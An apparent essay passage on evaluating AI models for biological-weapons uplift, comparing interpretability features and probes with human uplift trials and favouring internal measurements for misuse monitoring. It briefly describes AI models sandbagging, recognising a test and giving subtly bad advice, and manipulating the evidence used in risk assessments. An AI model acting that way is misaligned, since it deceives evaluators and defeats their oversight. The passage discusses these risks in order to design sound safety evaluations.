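An internal score would at most detect knowledge. Researchers would need to run trials on many models to learn whether those with higher scores give people more uplift. Few models have been through a large trial, so researchers cannot yet estimate that relationship with any precision.

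### Four combinations of results

An evaluator's search for a feature may or may not find it, and her trial may or may not show uplift. In all four cases, she should give the trial much more weight than the search when judging the model's capability.

| | Trial finds uplift | Trial finds no uplift |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature found** | Require strong safeguards. Test whether the feature or a probe helps a monitor detect misuse. | Check whether the trial could have detected dangerous uplift. Do not treat the feature as a contradiction. |
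| **Feature not found** | Require the same safeguards. Train a probe if the monitor needs one. | Check the trial in the same way. Do not count the missing feature as a second reassuring result. |

The evidence is easiest to misread when a model has a feature related to biological weapons but a trial measures no uplift. The feature is weak evidence that the trial missed an ability, because a safe model would very probably have the feature too. A small number of participants, frequent refusals or signs of sandbagging would be better reasons to doubt the trial. If the internal finding is more specific, for example that the model represents the correct answer while giving participants a wrong one, the evaluator should investigate before relying on the trial.

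When a trial finds uplift but researchers find no corresponding feature, the most likely explanation is a limitation of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The evaluator shouldn't delay safeguards while someone looks for the feature, because the thresholds concern people's performance. In the meantime, a separate classifier can protect the model without access to its activations.

If neither the internal tests nor the uplift tests find anything, a company that plans to publish the weights should demand stronger evidence than one that can add safeguards later. That evidence should include tests of the model after further training on biology. Any company should repeat the tests when it gives the model new tools, since the old results may no longer apply.

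### Which evidence should decide

The strongest reason to base the decision on behaviour is that the thresholds concern what people can do, which a controlled trial measures more directly than any feature can. But Anthropic says in its February report that it is hard to tell from strong results on its tests how much a model would help someone with a real project lasting months. This is partly because Anthropic does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are.

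Brent and McKelvey warn that flawed assessments and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. They challenge the idea that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier by citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One case does not show how many people could do the same with a biological weapon, but it suggests that an average result from volunteers could miss the unusually persistent person who matters most. The remedy is to choose participants better and give them more time, since features contain no information about a user's persistence.

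Internal checks deserve more weight where the model itself might distort the evidence. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic says risk analyses should consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. The same concern applies to a biology trial if the model can recognise the test and give subtly bad advice. Adding participants would not fix this, because the model could mislead all of them. The LAB-Bench steering experiment was an attempt to check for this internally, but its reassuring result adds only a little confidence.

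For now, internal measurements are most useful for monitoring. Detecting a request about biological weapons requires only that activations differ between harmful and harmless exchanges, which developers can test on thousands of labelled examples. Inferring uplift also requires knowing how those activations relate to what people achieve, and there is hardly any data on that. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, so whether it can release them safely now depends more on the quality of its monitors than on finding another feature for biological weapons.
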